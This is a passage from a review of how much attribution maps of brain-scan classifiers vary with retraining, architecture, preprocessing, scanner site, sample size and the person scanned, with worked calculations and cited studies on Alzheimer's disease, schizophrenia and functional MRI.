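Some regions recurred in the maps when the network was retrained. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues listed the five most heavily masked regions for each of the five data splits. Every list included at least one hippocampus and a parahippocampal gyrus, the strip of cortex beside it. The fusiform gyri appeared in four lists and the amygdalae in three, while the thalamus, putamen and pallidum each appeared in only one. A researcher with a single network could have reported any of these regions, including those absent from the other four lists.

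A more recent retraining experiment looks worse for attribution maps but is harder to interpret. In *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network ten times on 166 people with Alzheimer's disease and 512 healthy controls from OASIS-3. Agreement between the trained networks, measured by intraclass correlation (1 when all the networks give the same scores), stayed below 0.5 for all six explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Input×Gradient. In one person, two of the trained networks gave opposite signs to the same brain area's score.

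But the networks were only 75% accurate, slightly below the 75.5% they would have scored by calling everyone healthy. There is no particular reason to expect maps to agree when the networks behind them have learned little about the disease. Shi and colleagues also tried to discount real differences between the networks by sorting each map's scores and comparing scores of equal rank. This procedure appears to compare the sizes of the scores, regardless of where in the brain they lie. If so, the low agreement isn't direct evidence that the important regions differed between maps.

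### Changing the architecture

Differences in architecture can also lead networks to rely on different features. Convolutional networks build patterns from small neighbourhoods, whereas vision transformers can relate distant patches from the first layer. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares feature scores only between models that make the same predictions, and reports that the scores still depend on the type of model.

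In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer to detect cancer in lung scans, with accuracies of 97.9%, 98.6% and 93.8%. The networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach nearly identical diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning.

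LIME could produce low correlations even if the networks used the same regions. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* explains that each run blanks out a new random selection of patches, so two runs on the same network can rank the patches differently. For this reason, the brain-tumour study *NeuroNet19* ran LIME 20 times and averaged the results. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis report that LIME scores in a study predicting cognitive decline were often unstable between runs.

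The size of this problem is easy to calculate from repeated runs. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the correlations between repeated maps of network 1 and of network 2. If the noise is independent between runs, the observed correlation between the two networks' maps is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.25. If repeated maps of each network correlate at 0.9, the true correlation is 0.28, and the networks do differ greatly. If repeated maps correlate at only 0.3, the true correlation is 0.83, and most of the disagreement is noise. Poudel and Veksler used 1,000 blanked-out copies per map and the same patches for every network, which removes one source of variation. But they report no repeated runs, so their result is consistent with either case.

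On brain scans, how much two networks' maps overlap depends on the slice. In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer on single slices through the middle of the brain. For each network, they averaged the maps of everyone it classified as having Alzheimer's disease and kept the top 10% of pixels. They then calculated the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total number in both sets. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.10.

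On coronal slices, which cut the brain from ear to ear, the coefficient was 0.64 for the plain gradient and 0.67 for LIME. On sagittal slices, which separate left from right, the maps had little or no overlap whichever method was used, and the networks were less accurate, at 69% and 66%. Martin and colleagues attribute the better predictions from coronal slices to the hippocampi, which are prominent in that view. A clear, concentrated cue would also explain why the two architectures' maps overlapped more there. A slice along the midline misses the hippocampi, so the networks may have relied on different, weaker cues.

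A single visible lesion, such as a brain tumour, makes it easier for models' maps to agree but doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Empirical Evaluation of Post Hoc Interpretability Methods for Clinical Trust*, Grad-CAM maps from four architectures all centred on the tumour in the same scan and differed mainly in how far they spread around it. But according to *Interpretable four-class brain tumor MRI classification using a fine-tuned ResNet50*, Han and colleagues (2025) found that VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet attended to different regions.

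Martin and colleagues propose a way to interpret differences between maps across networks and explanation methods. If maps change with the explanation method but not with the network, the methods are measuring different things. If they change with the network but not with the method, the networks have probably learned different features. If they change with both, the cause is some interaction between the two. This scheme works only if the methods are independent, but several gradient-based methods share most of their formula.

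Comparing maps across networks assumes that the attribution method performs the same calculation on each one. Grad-CAM had to be adapted for the transformer, so the low overlap between its maps may come from the adaptation. Martin and colleagues also compared only one ResNet with one transformer for each kind of slice. Without several training runs of each, it is impossible to separate the effect of architecture from the differences that retraining the same network would produce. They also trained a 3D ResNet, their most accurate network at 83%, but made maps only for the two-dimensional networks.

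### Experiments that can separate the two causes

Rerunning a method on the same network and scan measures only the method's random noise, and many methods have none. The plain gradient gives the same map every time, whether or not that map is a good guide to what the network uses. To find out whether a difference between two maps is real, researchers have to change the scan and see how each network's output responds. In the example of the two hippocampi, lowering $a$ while holding $b$ constant changes model A's output but not model B's, as expected from their maps. The exchange of masks is the same kind of test on real networks.

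Artificial lesions offer another way to study why maps differ, because the researchers know where the information is. Oliveira and colleagues trained 15 networks from different random starts for each setting and kept the three most accurate. If the maps of two such networks differ in tissue far from any lesion, the cause is more likely to be noise or error than a real difference between the networks. Differences within the lesions are harder to interpret, because each slice had several lesions and a network might identify their shape from any one of them. Two maps that mark different lesions could therefore both be faithful.

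Researchers could also train networks that differ in a known way. For example, they could train one network on scans with the left hippocampus blanked out and another on scans with the right one blanked out, then compute attribution maps for both on the same intact scans. A useful attribution method should give these two networks clearly different maps. If it doesn't, then getting similar maps from ordinary retrained networks is no evidence that those networks use the same regions.

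## How do the dataset and its preparation change the map?

The comparisons so far changed the network but kept the scans the same. Researchers can also train a network on scans of other people, scans from other hospitals, or the same scans prepared differently. A cue from the scanner, the way volunteers were recruited, or the preparation software can look like anatomy on the map.

Preparation usually includes registration, which moves and stretches each scan to fit a template brain, so that a given voxel covers roughly the same part of the brain in everyone. Many researchers then skull-strip the scan, setting everything outside the brain to zero. Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, did this to keep their networks from learning misleading features, but Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut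 learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, argue that skull-stripping can itself create a misleading feature.

### Eight versions of the same scans

Tinauer and colleagues used 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls, all from ADNI. They matched the groups on age and sex, registered the scans and made eight versions of each. One version kept the skull and one was skull-stripped. The other six were black-and-white copies of these two, made at three brightness thresholds. The copies showed only shapes, with no contrast between grey and white matter. At the lowest threshold, most of the brain stayed white, so the stripped copy was close to a silhouette. Higher thresholds brought out the ventricles and then the hippocampi.

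For each version, the researchers trained a small 3D convolutional network 30 times, using three random starts for each of ten random samplings of the data. They made the maps with LRP. The table shows the average accuracy and how strongly the maps correlated with those for ordinary skull-stripped scans.

| Brightness threshold | Accuracy, skull kept | Accuracy, stripped | Map correlation, skull kept | Map correlation, stripped |
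|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary scan) | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.13 | reference |
| 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten percentage points and changed the maps almost completely. Tinauer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between the maps with and without it. They also compared the voxels with the top 10% of relevance in each map, and only about 1% of the voxels in the two sets combined appeared in both.

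Retraining alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The black-and-white networks were also trained separately, yet their maps for stripped scans correlated with the reference at 0.51 to 0.58. The explanation method causes part of the gap. Under the LRP rule in this study, a zero-valued voxel gets no relevance, so every map of a stripped scan is blank outside the brain. These shared blank areas raise the correlations between stripped versions, whereas a map of an unstripped scan can show relevance on the skull and scalp.

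### Is the brain's outline a shortcut?

Black-and-white skull-stripped scans were enough for 78% to 82% accuracy, and the maps for skull-stripped scans put most of the relevance at the edge of the tissue. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping lets the network use the sharp contour between the brain and the black background as a shortcut. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.

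But the outline also reflects the disease, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues point out that registration doesn't fully correct for this. A network that relies on the outline may therefore be measuring tissue loss. That cue would be biological, but it would be a poor guide to where the disease acts, because normal ageing and other dementias also shrink the brain. It would be an artefact only if the stripping software cut differently in patients and controls for reasons other than atrophy.

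The table also contains evidence that the outline was not the main cause of the higher accuracy. Turning unstripped scans black and white at the highest threshold raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.0%, about two thirds of the gain from skull-stripping. That threshold makes the ventricles and hippocampi stand out. The small network may have learned more easily from strong contrasts, wherever they were.

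The black-and-white results show that shape is enough for about the same accuracy, but they don't show what the network trained on ordinary stripped scans relied on, because that network also received grey-white contrast and might have used it. The maps are meant to settle this, but they all come from one positive-only LRP rule (α = 1, β = 0), of a kind that tended to mark sharp edges in earlier experiments. A more convincing test would give every stripped scan the same outline, leave the inside of the brain unchanged, and measure how much accuracy the trained network loses.

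The best evidence for the shortcut comes from scans outside ADNI. The team tested its networks on scans from Graz, 358 of patients in a dementia registry and 401 of controls in a stroke prevention study. The network for unstripped scans did as well there as in ADNI, at 72.3%. The network for stripped scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, losing almost all of its advantage, which suggests that the gain from skull-stripping was largely specific to ADNI.

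Tinauer and colleagues suspect that the brain masks caused the drop in accuracy. After skull-stripping, brain volumes in Graz were systematically offset from those in ADNI, which would mislead a network that relies on volume. The nine-point loss on ordinary stripped scans is the better evidence for this, since no threshold was involved. Two of the black-and-white stripped versions also fell, to 58.5% and 52.2%, where calling everyone healthy would have scored 52.8%. Those drops are weak evidence about skull-stripping, because the unstripped version at the 27.5% threshold fell from 72.7% to 51.9% without a brain mask. The thresholds themselves seem to transfer badly between cohorts.

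### Registration and the choice of atlas

Registration can remove a sign of disease before the network receives the scan. Affine registration moves, rotates and stretches the brain as a whole, so a small hippocampus stays small relative to its surroundings. Non-linear registration also warps the brain locally. Suppose a patient's hippocampus is 3 cm³ and the template's is 4 cm³. A perfect non-linear registration would give every scan a hippocampus of 4 cm³, and only the record of the warp would contain the patient's volume loss. A network trained on the warped scans couldn't use hippocampal volume, so a faithful map wouldn't mark the hippocampus because of its volume.

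Real registration is less exact, but published studies do differ in this step. Tinauer and colleagues used non-linear registration, while Jin, Zhou and colleagues used affine registration and gave their network only the grey matter (*Generalizable, Reproducible, and Neuroscientifically Interpretable Imaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease*, 2020). If the two studies' maps disagreed about the hippocampus, the difference in preparation alone could be the reason.

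When a network takes whole scans as input, researchers use an atlas afterwards to pool the voxel scores by region, and the atlas's borders can change the ranking of regions without any change in the map. If the hippocampus has a total score of 12 and the ventricles 10, an atlas that divides the hippocampus into three parts, with scores of 6, 4 and 2, puts the ventricles first. Averaging the voxel scores instead of summing them avoids this problem but favours small regions, because a small region can consist entirely of high-scoring voxels.

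When a network uses regional measurements, the atlas determines its inputs, so a different atlas requires a different network. Accuracy may give little reason to prefer one atlas over another. Jin and colleagues trained support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on grey matter volumes from atlases with 90 and 273 regions. The 90-region and 273-region atlases gave accuracies of 72.0% and 74.4% when tested on ADNI, and 81.1% and 81.3% when trained on ADNI and tested on the team's own patients. A researcher could defend either atlas, but the resulting lists of important regions would not contain the same names.

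### Scanners and hospitals

Suppose one hospital's scanner makes tissue at the base of the brain slightly brighter, and that hospital supplied 80% of the patients' scans but only 20% of the controls'. A network could reach 80% accuracy from that brightness alone, and its map would faithfully mark the base of the brain. Testing on new people from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the cue would work for them too.

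ADNI's scans are unevenly distributed in this way. Tinauer and colleagues drew their sample from 3,269 scans at 57 sites, which they list by site. One site supplied 83 scans of patients and 24 of controls, while another supplied 11 and 122. A rule could ignore the brain and label all of a site's scans as Alzheimer's disease if the site supplied a larger share of the patients' scans than of the controls'. By their counts, this rule would be right for about 70% of the scans in each group, close to the network's accuracy on unstripped scans.

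The rule would do worse on new people, because many participants had several scans and so a few individuals can account for a site's imbalance. The final sample was also smaller and matched on age and sex. The network for unstripped scans was just as accurate in Graz, which is direct evidence that it did not depend on recognising ADNI's sites. But the calculation shows how much a network could in principle gain from site, and matching on age and sex does not prevent this.

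In the MAC-Net study of children's cognitive scores, the network took scanner identity as an input alongside the brain measurements. Rahman and colleagues found that scanner identity received a substantial share of the attribution, as did head size, sex and head motion, although age ranked highest among these non-brain inputs. The network may have used scanner identity because children at different sites had different cognitive scores, or because it helped correct the brain measurements. In either case, its influence is visible because it has its own attribution score. A network that receives only a scan would have to infer the scanner from the image, and the attribution would then fall on whichever voxels carry that information.

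### One network, several cohorts

Researchers can test a map by applying the same trained network to another cohort. Since the network's weights stay the same, any change in the map comes from the people, their scans or how researchers prepared the scans. Brima and colleagues took networks trained on ADNI and applied them unchanged to OASIS-3.

The score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, was the leading non-imaging feature in both cohorts. The order of the remaining features within the diagnostic classes changed between cohorts. The high correlations that Brima and colleagues report are between explanation methods, so they don't measure agreement between the cohorts. The test's consistent top rank is unsurprising because, as the researchers acknowledge, the test is closely related to how doctors diagnose dementia.

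Recruitment alone can reorder features like these. In a linear model, the average size of feature $i$'s contribution is

$$I_i = |w_i| \times \text{average of } |x_i - x'_i|,$$

where $w_i$ is its weight and $x'_i$ its baseline value. Suppose a test score has a weight of 1 and age a weight of 0.5, and that people's ages typically lie 6 years from the baseline. In a cohort with many patients, test scores might typically lie 4 points from the baseline, which gives importances of 4 for the test and 3 for age. In a healthier cohort, where test scores lie only 1 point away, the importances are 1 and 3. The ranking reverses although the model is the same. The two real cohorts differ in just this respect, since people with Alzheimer's disease supplied 19% of the ADNI scans but only 5% of those from OASIS-3.

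The scan maps also looked different in OASIS-3, but this is weak evidence that the dataset changed them, because the few example cases were different people in each cohort. The network's diagnoses differed too, which could also explain the different maps. For example, the scan-only network classified the ADNI example patient with Alzheimer's disease as healthy and the OASIS-3 example patient as mildly impaired.

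Juglan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about scan maps. They trained networks to predict age and sex from 34,918 UK Biobank scans, then applied them to UK Biobank participants from another centre and to three outside cohorts of 108 to 319 people. The Input×Gradient maps, averaged within each cohort, looked alike across all four. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks may use general anatomical features rather than quirks of one dataset.

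The maps were more stable across cohorts than the network's accuracy. The average error in predicted age rose from 2.7 years in UK Biobank to between 5.0 and 5.8 years elsewhere, so a stable group map does not guarantee that the network works equally well. The similarity between maps is also hard to judge because the researchers assessed it by eye. They describe the patterns as specific to each task, yet they list the same regions for age and sex, including the brain stem, the deep structures and the insula. The similarity between cohorts may therefore partly reflect features that all brain scans share, which Input×Gradient tends to carry over into its maps.

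### A new network for each cohort

Training a separate network on each cohort is a harder test, because the networks can learn different cues. Jin and colleagues did this with 1,116 people from ADNI and 716 people scanned on six scanners in China. Networks trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease in one cohort were 86% to 87% accurate on the other.

Their maps came from an attention module, a layer that learns a weight for each position in a coarse grid and multiplies the network's internal features at that position by it. An attention weight shows how strongly the network amplifies a position, but not how much that position contributed to the prediction, since the features there may be close to zero or later layers may not use them. The result therefore applies only indirectly to the explanation methods in the earlier sections.

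Jin and colleagues averaged the attention weights within 273 regions. The two cohorts' group maps correlated at 0.59, which they describe as "strong reproducibility". At that correlation, a straight-line prediction from one map would account for about 35% of the variation in the other. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two top-10 lists would share about three regions (less than one by chance), and the top 82 regions of each map, the 30% that the researchers display, would have about 47 in common (about 25 by chance). The agreement is better than chance, but a researcher who had only one of the cohorts would probably report a top 10 that mostly differed from the other cohort's.

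Jin and colleagues don't report the correlation between networks trained on different samples from the same cohort, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the cohorts. If that correlation were also about 0.6, changing the cohort would have made almost no difference, whereas 0.95 would mean the cohort mattered a great deal.

The attention maps' correlations with the actual differences in grey matter between patients and controls were only 0.30 in the Chinese cohort and 0.22 in ADNI, so the two maps resemble each other more than either resembles the atrophy. However, when the team trained new networks on groups of regions, those trained on groups with higher attention were more accurate. The marked regions therefore do contain useful information about the disease, even if attention is a poor measure of how much each one has shrunk.

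A replication in Parkinson's disease found less agreement, even with nearly the same data. In *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and functional MRI features*, Germani, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2021 study that predicted symptom severity in 82 patients. They identified the same patients, though they used a scan from a different visit for four of them, and then prepared the functional MRI data again from the published description.

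For current severity, the important brain regions in the replication barely overlapped with the original ones. With one measure of brain activity, the replication's most important region, the left postcentral gyrus, was absent from the original list. With the other, none of the important regions matched exactly, though some were close, such as the middle cingulate cortex on the left side instead of the right.

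The choice of patients can't account for much of this, but several other things changed along with the preparation. Germani and colleagues had to rebuild the original atlas, and the most accurate combination of model and atlas was a different one. The models were also weak. The best explained 20.5% and 12.4% of the variation in current severity, compared with 24.2% and 30.4% in the original. When the researchers chose the model and atlas without using the test patient, the first figure fell to 4.9% and the second fell below zero, meaning the model did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Attribution maps from models this weak can't be expected to agree.

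The study also used conventional machine learning, such as linear regression and decision trees, and took feature importances directly from the fitted models, so it doesn't test attribution maps of neural networks. As in the comparison of ADNI and OASIS-3, the most important feature was a clinical score. In the replication's models for predicting symptoms one, two and four years later, that score was the initial severity of symptoms.

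### The number of people

Small samples make rankings unreliable even when everything else is perfect. Take two standardised regions that correlate at $r = 0.95$, and suppose the best possible linear model gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Researchers have to estimate these weights from $n$ people. The estimated difference between the weights has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-r)}},$$

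where $\sigma^2$, the variation that the model can't explain, is 0.648 here.

| People in the sample | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking the regions in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | less than 0.1% |

As with the two hippocampi, ranking the regions in the wrong order barely lowers accuracy. Swapping the two weights would lower the variation explained from 35.2% to 34.8%. The more the regions overlap, the more people it takes to rank them, so a study may have enough people to predict a disease well but far too few to determine which of several related regions matters most.

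The seven schizophrenia networks from the first section, which learned from only 192 brains, may be an example. The researchers rejected four of them because too much of the score lay outside the brain, and a fifth because its maps did not clearly separate patients from controls. In the remaining two, the top 1% of voxels by group difference did not overlap. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* names the small sample as a possible cause and suggests that implausible maps may indicate memorised data. But the networks also differed in design and earlier training, and the researchers did not vary the sample size, so its effect remains a guess.

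Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. MAC-Net's rankings still shifted between training sets from one large cohort. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their participants, so rankings from separate samples of the same size would probably differ more. A larger sample also doesn't help against a cue that comes from the hospitals. If patients and controls are still scanned on different scanners, more scans only let the network learn the difference between the scanners more precisely.

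## How much of the variation comes from the people scanned?

Two people with the same illness can have different brains, and a faithful map should show the difference. Some disagreement between people's maps therefore reflects differences between the patients, even when the trained network, explanation method and scanner are the same.

The explanation method partly determines how much maps should differ between people. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for everyone, while contributions relative to a baseline differ from person to person. Identical maps for all patients would therefore be correct for a gradient method but would indicate a failure in a method that measures contributions.

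### Patients with the same diagnosis

Normative modelling measures how much patients differ from one another. Researchers use healthy people to learn how much grey matter to expect at each place in the brain for a given age and sex. They then score each new person by

$$z = \frac{\text{observed volume} - \text{expected volume}}{\text{uncertainty of the prediction}}.$$

Thomas Wolfers and colleagues applied this to 163 patients with schizophrenia in 2018. *Replicating extensive brain structural heterogeneity in individuals with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* (Wolfers, Rokicki and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis in two new samples, counting a $z$ below −2.6 as an extreme loss. Patients with schizophrenia had four to five times as many voxels with an extreme loss as healthy people, but these were seldom in the same place from one patient to the next. *Regional, circuit and network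 heterogeneity of brain abnormalities in psychiatric disorders* (Segal, Parkes and colleagues, 2023) applied the same cut-off to 1,032 brain regions. The table gives the overlap at the place where the most people had an extreme loss.

| Sample | Patients with schizophrenia | Overlap in patients | Overlap in healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfers and colleagues, first replication | 94 | 9.6% | 2.8% |
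| Wolfers and colleagues, second replication | 105 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Segal and colleagues | 383 | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The 9.6% in the first replication represents nine people. Segal and colleagues also studied autism, depression and three other diagnoses, and the overlap never exceeded 7%. In people with a first episode of psychosis, *Extreme deviations from the normative model reveal cortical heterogeneity* reports a maximum of 6.4%, only slightly more than the 5.4% in controls.

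These percentages may exaggerate how much patients differ from one another, because the cut-off is so strict. About 0.5% of healthy people fall below −2.6 at any given location. If schizophrenia lowered the volume of a region by one standard deviation in every patient, only 5.5% of patients would fall below the cut-off. Wolfers and colleagues also tried a cut-off of −1.96, and still found only a few regions where more than 5% of patients had an extreme loss. A shared loss of one standard deviation would have put 17% of patients below that line, but a shared loss of a third of that size would have put only about 5% there. The data therefore rule out a large loss common to most patients across much of the brain, but not a small one. A small common loss would also explain why the average difference between patients and controls in frontal and temporal regions appeared in all three of the Wolfers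 samples.

Patients may also have more in common when connected regions are counted. Segal and colleagues took each region with an extreme loss and listed every region whose activity normally correlates with it. Up to 53% of patients with schizophrenia then had a region in common, but so did 33% of the controls, because each region with an extreme loss adds many correlated regions to the list.

A classifier can work well even if few patients have extreme losses in the same place. Spaeth, Fraza and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Individual Neuroanatomical Alterations to Schizophrenia Psychopathology with Normative Modeling*, fitted their model to 7,957 healthy people and again found extreme losses in different places in different patients. Regional deviations still predicted the diagnosis with an area under the curve of 0.79. If a network makes its predictions from many small deviations like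 these, the brightest region on a group map may be close to normal in most patients.

### Age, sex and the training sample

Grey matter shrinks across most of the brain between the ages of 20 and 70, and Wolfers and colleagues found the largest age differences in frontal areas. If a map measures contributions against one average brain, an older person's frontal score can reflect age as well as disease.

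Sex can affect how much maps vary. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained 50 networks on ADNI scans, with equal numbers of men and women of similar ages. Balanced accuracy was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men, and regional LRP scores varied more among the men. Alzheimer's disease may affect men's brains in more varied ways. The networks' outputs may also have varied more for men, which would make the scores vary more because LRP divides the output among the voxels. Comparing men and women who received the same output would help separate these explanations.

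Age and sex account for little of what makes a person's functional connectivity unusual. *Cognitive-Behavioral Predictors of Individual Variability of Functional Connectivity in Healthy Young Adults* (Hawco, Gallucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that demographics, sleep, sex and brain volume together explained 9% of the variation in how much each person's connectivity differed from everyone else's, in a sample of 1,012. Correcting for these factors would leave most of that variation.

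The choice of people also affects the predictor itself. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, drew 400 unrelated healthy adults from one project, split them into two groups of 200, and trained a model on each. They repeated this 100 times with new draws. The intraclass correlation between the two models' weights stayed below 0.3 for cognitive scores, compared with about 0.5 for models that predicted sex. Differences between scanners can't explain this, because the project scanned everyone on the same scanner. Doubling the sample and making other adjustments raised the correlation for cognitive scores only slightly, to less than 0.4.

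*Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, 2023) shows that the problem is smaller with much larger samples. With 2,600 participants, average intraclass correlations reached 0.75 after each weight was replaced with the covariance between its feature and the prediction. Both studies examined model weights, not attribution maps of deep networks, but the people in the training set affect weights and maps in the same way. Tian and Zalesky also found that comparing cross-validation folds overstates reliability because the training sets share most of their participants.

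### The same person on different days

Functional connectivity changes with what a person is doing or feeling during the scan. Geerligs (2015) found that individual differences in connectivity are partly stable traits and partly specific to the person's mental state.

Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, measured how similar connectivity patterns were between people, tasks and sessions, using nine people with ten sessions each, at rest and during four tasks. The pattern common to everyone and the pattern specific to each person each accounted for 35% to 40% of the total similarity. Most of the rest came from the way each person's connectivity changed with the task, and only about 5% from the session. Mood also seems to matter little, since *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily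 Affect* attributes less than 3% of the variation to it.

The session effect was small partly because Gratton and colleagues pooled five sessions for each estimate, which averages out much of the noise. A patient usually has one scan of a few minutes. These results also describe the connectivity that goes into a predictor, and the predictor's maps could vary much more than connectivity as a whole if it depends heavily on a few changeable connections.

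A study of structural scans suggests that some of the change between scans is worth keeping. In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise dementia and applied them to 6,448 scans of 1,256 people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. Each person's LRP maps looked fairly stable over the years but changed gradually. Adding a summary of the maps to the networks' output improved forecasts of who would develop dementia. The maps therefore contained information that the output alone did not, but this information may have come from anatomy that LRP carries over from the scan rather than from what the networks used.

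### Seventy-four people with repeat scans

Bhat and colleagues directly measured how much one person's attribution map changes between visits. They trained a network on functional connectivity data from ADNI to predict scores on two cognitive tests used in Alzheimer's research, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the ADAS-Cog13. They used 611 of the 875 participants for training, 132 for deciding when to stop training, and 132 for testing. They trained the network from three random starts, then kept the weights fixed.

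The maps come from a form of occlusion in which the researchers set all the connections of one large brain network, such as the visual or limbic network, to zero. There are seven such networks, so each person's map is a list of seven numbers. The researchers compared these maps by rank correlation. Of the 132 test participants, 74 had scans from later visits, between one and twelve each. The table gives the average correlations for these 74 people.

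| Maps compared | MMSE | ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, two halves of one session | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Same person, two visits | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Different people, two visits | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The last row comes from a permutation test, which estimates how well the maps would agree if it made no difference whose they were. Bhat and colleagues paired each person's first map with the later maps of a randomly chosen other person and averaged the correlations over all 74 people. They repeated this 10,000 times, keeping each person's later maps together as a block because maps of the same person are not independent.

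For the MMSE, the 10,000 shuffled averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.55, so none reached the real value of 0.61. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles do at least as well as the real pairing, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1} = \frac{0+1}{10{,}000+1} \approx 0.0001.$$

This is strong evidence that something in the maps persists within a person, but the effect is modest, about 0.15 for either score. It also varies widely between participants. For at least a tenth of them, the MMSE maps agreed with their own later maps at 0.34 or less, which is below the average agreement between maps from different people.

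The correlations can be used to estimate roughly how much of the variation comes from each source. Suppose each score is the sum of a part common to everyone, a lasting personal part, a part specific to the visit, and noise that differs between the halves of a session. If these parts are independent, each correlation equals the share of the variation that the two maps have in common. For the MMSE, the common part is then 46%, the personal part 15%, the visit 32% and the remaining noise 7%. Of the 54% that isn't common to everyone, only about 28% persists from one visit to another. These figures are approximate because rank correlations don't divide up exactly.

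A low figure is unsurprising for functional MRI, because the network's inputs are not very repeatable either. Bhat and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which individual connections had an average intraclass correlation of 0.29 between repeat scans.

### What the split leaves mixed together

The 32% of the variation attributed to the visit combines real change with measurement noise. The median gap between visits was 24 months, and for a quarter of the pairs it was more than four years. Almost half of the full cohort had mild cognitive impairment or dementia, which can progress a long way in that time, and a good map should change as the disease spreads.

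The 7% figure for noise within a session is probably too low. Bhat and colleagues filtered out fluctuations faster than one cycle every ten seconds, then put the odd-numbered brain images of a session in one half and the even-numbered ones in the other. If images were taken every three seconds, neighbouring images would be nearly the same, and so would the two halves. Some of the apparent change between visits may therefore be noise that this comparison could not detect. The researchers also corrected the halves, but not the repeat visits, for differences between scanning protocols, which may have widened the gap between the within-session and between-visit results.

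Some of the 15% may not be specific to the individual. Someone who returns after two years has the same sex, often the same diagnosis, and probably the same hospital, while a randomly chosen stranger may differ in all of these. Shuffling only among people with the same diagnosis and scanner would be a stricter test. But Bhat and colleagues suggest that the individual part could be larger than it appears, because strangers' maps already agree so well that a person's own maps can't agree much more.

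Part of that agreement may come from how they deleted the networks. A connection between two brain networks disappears when either is deleted, so it counts towards both scores. If the seven networks were equal in size, deleting one would remove about a quarter of all connections, and over 90% of these would also be removed by deleting one of the other networks. Deleting only the connections within each network would avoid this overlap. The deletions are also much larger than those used to train the predictor, which removed five regions at a time, whereas an average brain network contains about 29.

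The result is also limited because the predictor is weak. It explains less than a tenth of the variation in cognitive scores, so it may respond mainly to features that all brains share. A more accurate predictor might produce maps more specific to each person, or maps that are just as variable.

By contrast, the masks in Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' experiment on structural scans changed far less between sessions than after retraining. Their classifier was far more accurate, and anatomy changes less from day to day than brain activity does. The large drop between visits may therefore be specific to functional MRI, to weak predictors or to the long gap.

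### A design that could separate them

Disease would have little time to progress between scans taken a few days apart. Researchers could, for example, scan 50 people four times within a month and once more two years later. If maps from the same month correlated at only 0.65, most of the drop to 0.61 would come from noise and day-to-day fluctuation. If they correlated at 0.90, most of it would come from slower changes, such as ageing and disease, provided the scanner stayed the same.

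To measure how much variation the network and the explanation method add, the researchers would compute a map of every scan with, say, ten retrained networks and three methods. For 50 people with five scans each, that makes 7,500 maps. They would use every combination because the sources of variation may interact. For example, two networks that agree about a person on Monday could respond differently to the same small change in brain activity on Tuesday. An experiment that varied one thing at a time would miss this.

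No study appears to have split the variation in this way. Bhat and colleagues trained three networks but compared maps only within each network and averaged the results. They know of no earlier work that tested individual maps from a connectivity-based predictor of cognition on repeat scans. In the studies Munroe and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested group-level maps under changes in the training data, the preparation, the initial weights or other settings.

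Scans suitable for a first attempt already exist. Gratton and colleagues' participants had ten sessions each, and *Individual Variability and Test-Retest Reliability Revealed by Ten Repeated Resting-State Brain Scans* describes a dataset with ten scans per person within one month. Researchers could use both datasets to measure how much maps fluctuate over days or weeks, but neither focuses on Alzheimer's disease, so they couldn't be used to measure how maps change as the disease progresses.

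## Can a region matter to the model but not to the disease?

Even a faithful map that stays the same after retraining and rescanning can mark a region that the disease doesn't affect. This happens when the region improves the model's predictions by helping it remove noise from another region. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

### A region that cancels noise

Let $z$ be the disease signal and $d$ a nuisance such as head motion. They are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The measurements of two regions are

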